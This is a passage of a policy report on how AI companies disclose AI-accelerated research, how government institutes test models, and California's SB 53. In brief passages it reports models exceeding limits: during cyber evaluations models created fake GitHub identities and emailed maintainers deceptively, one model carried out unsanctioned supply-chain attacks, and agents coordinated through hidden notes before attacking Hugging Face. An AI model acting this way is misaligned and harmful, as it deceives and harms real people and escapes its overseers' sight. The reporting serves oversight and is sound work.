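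The text that a company removes from a public report can be the part that matters most. When Claude Mythos Preview turned out much better than the trend predicted, Anthropic credited human researchers rather than AI in the system card. It had interviewed the people involved, and it called those interviews its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", in a passage that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes. Outside reviewers received more detail, but everyone else had to take the company's word on whether AI had sped up the development of its best model, which is one of the most important things for an observer to know.

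### Comparing the companies

Several companies publish the share of their code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems by May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar figures from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the share at 80% in an interview. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it.

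These numbers aren't directly comparable because each company counts in its own way, and an interview is unlikely to explain how. The share of code written by AI is also a weak indicator from now on because it can't go above 100%. At Anthropic, AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output then more than tripled, while the share had little room to rise.

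Anthropic's figures on who leads the work are more informative. As of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected it and approved the result. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. OpenAI's *Research Acceleration* includes measures of staff productivity, the speed of experiments, researchers' use of coding agents, and how often people had to step in on tasks of different lengths. The last measure could be especially useful over time, because it would show how long AI can work on real research before a person has to step in.

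Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has proposed a value of these metrics at which it would limit its work. They also object that a person can approve code without understanding it. An intervention rate doesn't show whether a researcher read the code or only checked that it ran.

Meta and xAI don't appear in that comparison of research figures, but Meta took part in a broader exercise, METR's first Frontier Risk Report. METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about whether the companies could control them. Each company decided which of its private evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the report. xAI did not take part, so outsiders learned nothing about its internal models from the exercise.

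Most of the detailed outside criticism so far concerns Anthropic, which has let METR read private versions of its reports. A company that discloses less gives critics less to correct, so a long list of known errors is not a sign that a company is less reliable than its rivals.

### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic's best-known productivity figure is its eightfold rise in merged code per contributor. It is a mean, so it doesn't describe the typical engineer. The company divides all the code merged in the second quarter of 2026 by the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months. Accounts of the figure differ on the baseline. Anthropic's summary compares today's output with 2021 to 2025, while other accounts use 2021 to 2024 or 2024 alone.

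Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. He started with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and "everything else" includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumed that AI doesn't help with any of the other work. That part is then the same before and after AI, and cancels out when one divides the new output by the old:

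growth in research output = (growth in code)^β

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, β is 0.5, and eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much research. Kwa calls this multiplier "researcher uplift". An uplift of 2.83 means AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything.

He chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The choice greatly affects the result. The table below applies his formula to three values of β and shows what happens if the eightfold rise overstates the growth in useful code.

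| Growth in useful code | A third of time spent coding | Half | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times, as reported | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.4 times, if AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times, if much of it is also nearly useless | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

With the reported figure, uplift is above 2 only if researchers spent more than a third of their time coding. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its staff divided their time before AI and how they divide it now.

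Kwa also checked whether the result depends on how easily code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would move their time to the other work, and they would have to code about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times would be enough. Uplift is similar in both cases, at 2.75 and 2.91 respectively. This is partly luck, because the effect of substitution almost cancels out when code output grows by about 7.4 times, and Anthropic's figure is close to that.

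When he assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Kwa's estimate is weakest in how it counts code, because AI tends to write more lines for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten of the developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as the central figure, and correcting for it lowers his estimate to about 2. He doubts the correction should be much larger, because output per person jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times the baseline in a single quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code.

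People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with otherwise. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Anthropic also sells software, and if much of the extra code went into products, its research would have sped up by less.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools alone. If AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 becomes 3.22.

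Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa put too much weight on one metric. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5 times and the argument fails. The bottom row of the table supports him, since none of its values reaches 2.

The formula and the robustness check are good reasons to think the eightfold figure reflects a substantial gain. But they can't show that the gain is more than twofold, because that depends on facts about the code that only Anthropic can check.

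### From researchers to overall progress

Even a reliable figure for researcher uplift would overstate how much faster AI is improving, since research also needs computing power for experiments. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the speed of algorithmic progress as

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment computing)^0.45

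If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to the extra compute in larger training runs, which companies would do anyway. The overall speed-up is therefore 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times.

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code, but its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview put the effect of AI "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall pace of progress. Both statements could be true, because the amount of code and the pace of progress are different quantities.

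Estimates of how large an uplift would double overall progress differ much more. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3. He understands that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives about 8. Anthropic, whose staff had reported an uplift of 4, wrote in the system card that doubling would take roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that number and asked the company to publish the model behind it or let outsiders review it privately. How worrying the survey result is depends on which estimate is right, because an uplift of 4 is close to Greenblatt's figure but far below Anthropic's.

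### Why staff surveys mislead

The early-2025 trial that Kwa used to estimate wordiness is better known for finding that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developers could use AI. They took about 20% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That slowdown is out of date because it involved tools from early 2025, and inexperience with AI explains part of it. In later METR survey data, a wide range of engineers and researchers put their own uplift at around 2, according to Kwa. METR could no longer repeat the original experiment because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests the tools had become useful, but it also makes the later self-reports hard to check against measured working times. METR's newer pilot doesn't show whether those reports are accurate either,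 because it compared two models with each other rather than work with and without AI.

The part of the 2025 result that still holds is the gap between what people believed and what was measured. People who were wrong about the direction of an effect could easily be wrong about its size.

People also interpret survey questions about productivity in different ways. An employee who reports that AI makes them "four times as productive" might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without it, though much of that work may have been worth doing only because AI made it quick. They might instead mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many colleagues, which helps a company less than making its existing staff four times as fast, because large teams are hard to coordinate. Or they might mean the share of the work that AI does. Greenblatt complained that the Mythos Preview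 system card didn't make clear which of these Anthropic had asked about, how it had worded the question or how seriously it took the answers. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI had sped researchers up by a factor of 1.55.

By October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their work by a factor of about 12. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the informal polls behind this estimate, in which staff added emoji reactions to Slack messages. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

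The staff's figure of 12 isn't absurd, though. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. If progress doubles while training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the uplift must be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. She then allows for easy discoveries running out sooner when research goes faster, and arrives at about 10, which she notes is close to the staff's figure.

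That is a coincidence between a rough model and a rougher poll. It is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for a few months earlier. Perhaps October's internal models were much better, AI now helps with a lot of work other than coding, or AI caused less of the doubling than METR believes. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

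### What METR found in the February risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in March and April and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it.

Anthropic had reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't replace the company's entry-level researchers, it couldn't automate research in other fields either. But the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests, so they could no longer show that it couldn't replace those researchers. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

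METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the survey's flaws. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer, but a 45% chance would not justify calling a risk very low. Staff could also read in the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

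Five of the 16 participants gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people who gave worrying answers can lower the number of such answers but not raise it.

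METR also had a more basic objection, that a company can speed up its research dramatically before AI replaces anyone completely. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could accelerate enormously and the survey would not have detected it.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of science. That reasoning works only for a released model, because a model kept inside the company has no public record to make up for a weak survey.

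The review did some good. METR sent Anthropic its objections in March and a draft in April, then revised the review to reflect corrections it expected the company to make, including to the miscount. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option below 1%, and suggested measures that don't depend on opinion, such as spending and the efficiency of algorithms. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the entire review. It didn't do so, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

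### One number, two wordings

In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version did not include this admission. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its November review, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

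The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress anywhere near that precisely. A reader of the public report would reasonably have concluded that the company was some way from doubling that pace, while a reader of the private report would have seen a considerable chance that it already had.

Such a small difference mattered only because Anthropic's own safety policy set the threshold at 2, which METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed by July. Anyone reading a company's statement about a threshold should therefore look for the estimate and its range, which are more useful than knowing only which side of the threshold the company believes it is on.

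### The threshold in the S-1

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly in November. The company first wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its findings that same week. On 10 November, Anthropic filed an amended S-1 saying it had met the threshold.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve, compared with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, argued on 6 November that the company had already met both conditions.

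Under the words "observe or expect", Anthropic could announce either that its progress had doubled or that it expected it to. It based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and expressly not on what it had observed from current ones. It thus accepted that the threshold applied, but not that the doubling had already happened, and avoided contradicting its August report.

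It is sensible to base a safety threshold on expected progress, because a warning that comes only after progress has doubled comes late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than an observed rate, which a reviewer can recalculate from test results, as METR did with the 1.97. A forecast about unreleased models depends on the company's judgement, and Anthropic's filing didn't give investors the evidence behind its forecast.

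The statement carries some extra weight because a company preparing to sell shares can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, which gives it a reason to disclose bad news that it might leave out of a blog post. The same fear encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, so a warning that something "may" happen is weaker evidence than a statement that the company has met a specific condition. In April, Anthropic wrote that the doubling was well short of happening and would take about ten times the uplift it then saw. Seven months later it told investors that the threshold applied. Staff estimates of their own speed-up roughly tripled in that time, from 4 to 12, though the polls were so different that the comparison may not mean much. Anthropic's April estimate of its distance from the threshold now looks far too large, and Greenblatt publicly questioned it at the time.

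## Testing by government institutes

Governments can sometimes test AI models themselves instead of relying on what companies tell them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ technical staff who examine frontier models, sometimes before release. They need the company's agreement to get a model that early. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because it has legal authority to request information from companies.

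### The institutes

AISI began work in November 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and until then had shared its results mostly with the rest of the government and AI companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of how those results had changed over two years.

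CAISI also dates from 2023, when the Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its core work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, and Chris Fall took over.

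By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which calls it "tiny". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a copy of the same Associated Press story, adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A centre that doesn't publish can still inform officials, but nobody outside the government can check its findings or notice if political pressure changes them.

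Other countries are also building institutes. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set one up, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research organisation. Governments without an institute can use the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose experts collect other people's evidence but don't test models themselves. They sort the risks into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and harm to society from widespread use. Such a report saves each government from reading the research itself, but it can't fill the gaps left when companies keep their data private.

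### How a pre-release test works

Testing starts with an offer from the company. CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, bringing the total to five companies, not including Meta.

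The United States has had a second route for testing since August 2026, a White House framework that grew out of an executive order. Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, a developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted, and the May draft didn't give it even that role, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

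The company then provides access to the model. Under the CAISI agreements, developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). A model with its safeguards on will often refuse to write an attack, so testers couldn't tell whether it was capable of writing one. People familiar with the White House framework told *Fortune*'s AI newsletter that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Under the reported terms, the models are then kept in high-security environments that log all access, and even the company's own employees face limits on using them.

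The government can keep this access for up to 30 days. The May draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Under the order, the window ends when the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who get it before the public, so the government's access may end some time before the launch. Press accounts usually describe the window as the 30 days before release.

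To test a model, the staff give it software tools, a task and a limit on how much text it may process. In "The Last Ones", one of the tests that AISI and CAISI use, the model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model makes ten attempts, and the testers record how far it gets each time. The network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so a model that finishes could probably take over a small, badly protected business but not necessarily a well-guarded one.

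Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, during AISI's cyber evaluations, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents, but Nolan reports that researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned to real targets. On 1 October AISI published an account of how it had tightened its security and what it still had to do. Companies have good reason to care about this, because an institute that asks for a model without its safeguards also has to contain it.

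After the test, the institute reports to the government and usually to the company. The public has no right to the results. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and nondisclosure rules protect what the company hands over. The company then decides whether to release the model, because the order expressly doesn't authorise a licensing or preclearance requirement.

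### What the institutes have found

CAISI's most detailed recent publications are about Chinese models that were already public, which it could test without a pre-release agreement. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI used a method much like Epoch AI's index, but rated the difficulty of individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It used 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

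The two estimates differ mostly because they use different benchmarks. DeepSeek's report left out the tests in the last three rows of this table.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
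| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

PortBench is CAISI's own test, and its questions have never been public, so no developer could have trained a model on them. The abstract puzzles have had only limited exposure. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make a gap of eight months more believable than one of two. But the gap varies by field. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every test, partly because the tests were nearly saturated.

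In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) a month earlier. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models.

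Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a web-page coding test by Arena, an AI evaluator. This seems to conflict with the institutes' assessment, but both can be right because building web pages and breaking into browsers are different skills. The institutes' result was also preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark.

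The institutes had also switched off the safeguards on the American models. This is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but the results are a less useful guide to which model would help a criminal more, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against such use. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2, and pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

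Repeated tests are more useful than a single test for judging the speed of progress. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 also found that the Chinese model led its domestic rivals but lagged behind American models (CAISI, 2025). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI estimates open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI's range isn't directly comparable with CAISI's figure of eight months, which measures the gap between Chinese and American models. Both exclude models that American companies haven't released, so the true lag behind the frontier is probably longer.

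AISI publishes some findings about American models. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A company might prefer not to announce such a result itself, which is a good argument for letting an outside institute publish.

### A framework the public can't read

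On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to the new framework for reviewing models. The administration said it would not publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know about it.

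Nolan's sources described the covered models as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but one source said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "a risk to national security". Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. CAISI can test those after release, but by then anyone can download them and no government can recall them.

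Some smaller companies fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected instead that secret rules would become a licensing system more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The two want different policies, but because the text is secret, neither can use it to show whether their fears are justified.

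Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI depends heavily on American companies for the models it tests, so Britain could lose much of its early access under a ban.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is a separate agreement, and President Trump did publish it. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

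1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

Under the accord, all reports go to the company's own board, and nothing goes to the government. The accord creates no legal duty, although its text allows that laws might eventually follow. It could still help, because a company that monitors capabilities during training will have better records if a law later requires them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies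 were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Britain's arrangements are voluntary too, and two parliamentary committees questioned them in September. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, what incidents companies had to report, and whether the government was considering new legal requirements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced a hearing for 13 October, to which AISI was also invited. One of the committee's proposed questions was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

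### What a test before release misses

Unlike the public, a government institute can test a model before launch, without its safeguards, using questions that the developers have never seen. Its testers can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which outside groups such as METR generally lack. This makes the institutes well suited to judging how dangerous a finished model is.

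Government institutes are much less well placed to follow AI progress inside a company. A review that begins only when a launch is planned never covers a model that the company keeps for itself. When companies are told to submit launch-ready versions of other models, they use those models internally for longer before any outside test. The reported limits on staff access would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, but only at the end of development.

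The Hugging Face attack shows how much can happen in that time. OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. The attack took place in July. An institute that tests models only in the weeks before a launch would have had no reason to run a test during those two months.

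The tests are also limited in what they cover. The June order defines covered models by their cyber abilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but only average at hacking might not qualify. CAISI's five fields include software engineering, which is relevant, but not AI research itself. Testers also cannot learn from the model alone how much faster a company's research has become. They would need internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic.

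OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that policymakers have "limited visibility" into how far AI is speeding up its own development, and that tests triggered by a launch may not be enough. It proposes that CAISI develop ways to measure this speedup, that companies share their measurements with CAISI, and that approved outside assessors check them periodically. The assessors would also examine powerful models in internal use. A government would learn far more about the pace of progress from this than from another round of tests before launch.

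### Should access stay voluntary?

The main argument for voluntary access is speed. The June order presents cooperation with industry as the alternative to "overly burdensome regulation", and companies that wanted a 14-day review were worried about losing time to competitors. An agreement is also quicker to change than a law. CAISI renegotiated its first two agreements and added three companies without new legislation. Fall, its director at the time, said working with companies helped the centre expand its work "at a critical moment".

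The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to enforcement against them. That is a good reason to keep testers separate from enforcers. The article suggests that CAISI carry out the reviews and that another office impose restrictions, but only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. It also argues that because companies can stop sharing information, the decision to review a model shouldn't depend on what they volunteer.

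Others want legal duties because they think the voluntary approach has failed. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said after the summer's incidents that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal use. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued that the United States needs the kind of body that the June order was written to avoid creating.

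Its example was the Commerce Department's decision on 12 June, ten days after the order, to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no statute sets the standards or lets a company challenge them, so a president could favour some firms and punish others.

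It is unclear how much what happened to Anthropic influenced OpenAI's decision. But the episode weakens the claim that voluntary access builds trust, because a company now has to consider what the government might do with the test results. It also shows that a government can block a model without formal power to license models. Clear legal rules would protect companies as well as the public.

OpenAI wants testing to become compulsory for the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a launch, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI has its own interest in this proposal, because it also wants the federal system to override state laws on the same risks. It asks Congress to fund CAISI properly first and to set a deadline for each test. If the centre missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment,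 the developer could release the model without penalty. If the centre were still as small as it was in November 2026, many models might be released untested.

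## Reporting duties in California and the rest of the United States

California can demand some information by law, while CAISI has to negotiate for access. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

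SB 53 is a deliberately modest law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, followed it a year later with SB 53, which mostly requires companies to describe their own safety practices. Legislators then removed several provisions to satisfy opponents, including independent audits from 2030, the publication of companies' risk assessments of internal models, and fines of up to $10 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

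### Who is covered and what they publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later training. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 4 × 10^25 to teach the model to reason, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the law when it starts training such a model. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The fines apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so.

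Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

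Every large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits these risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. The developer writes the framework's rules itself but must follow them. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must cover basics such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report does not have to cover training compute, staff, spending, or how much of the research AI does.

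Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator with a subpoena should therefore be able to see what a company removed.

### What the state receives in confidence

Companies submit the more interesting information to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page.

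| What the company provides | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | The document, with redactions |
| Transparency report | Everyone | By the model's release | The document, with redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Nothing |
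| Report of a critical safety incident | OES | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised totals, from 2027 |
| Warning of an incident that puts life in imminent danger | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | Not specified |

Both deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company discovers it. A company with poor monitoring will therefore report later than one with good monitoring, without breaking the law.

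Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' disclosures are exempt from California's public records law. OES can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but legislators may receive versions without the details that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. Because few companies train frontier models, OES may have to keep the report very vague to avoid identifying them.

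The internal-use summaries circulate even less. The statute requires OES to review incident reports, but not the summaries. The annual report doesn't have to include them, and the statute doesn't expressly allow OES to pass them on. Within OES, only staff with a specific need to know have access to them. California could therefore hold a useful warning about an unreleased model without any specialist in Washington, or even in the rest of the state government, ever reading it.

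### Protection for employees who speak up

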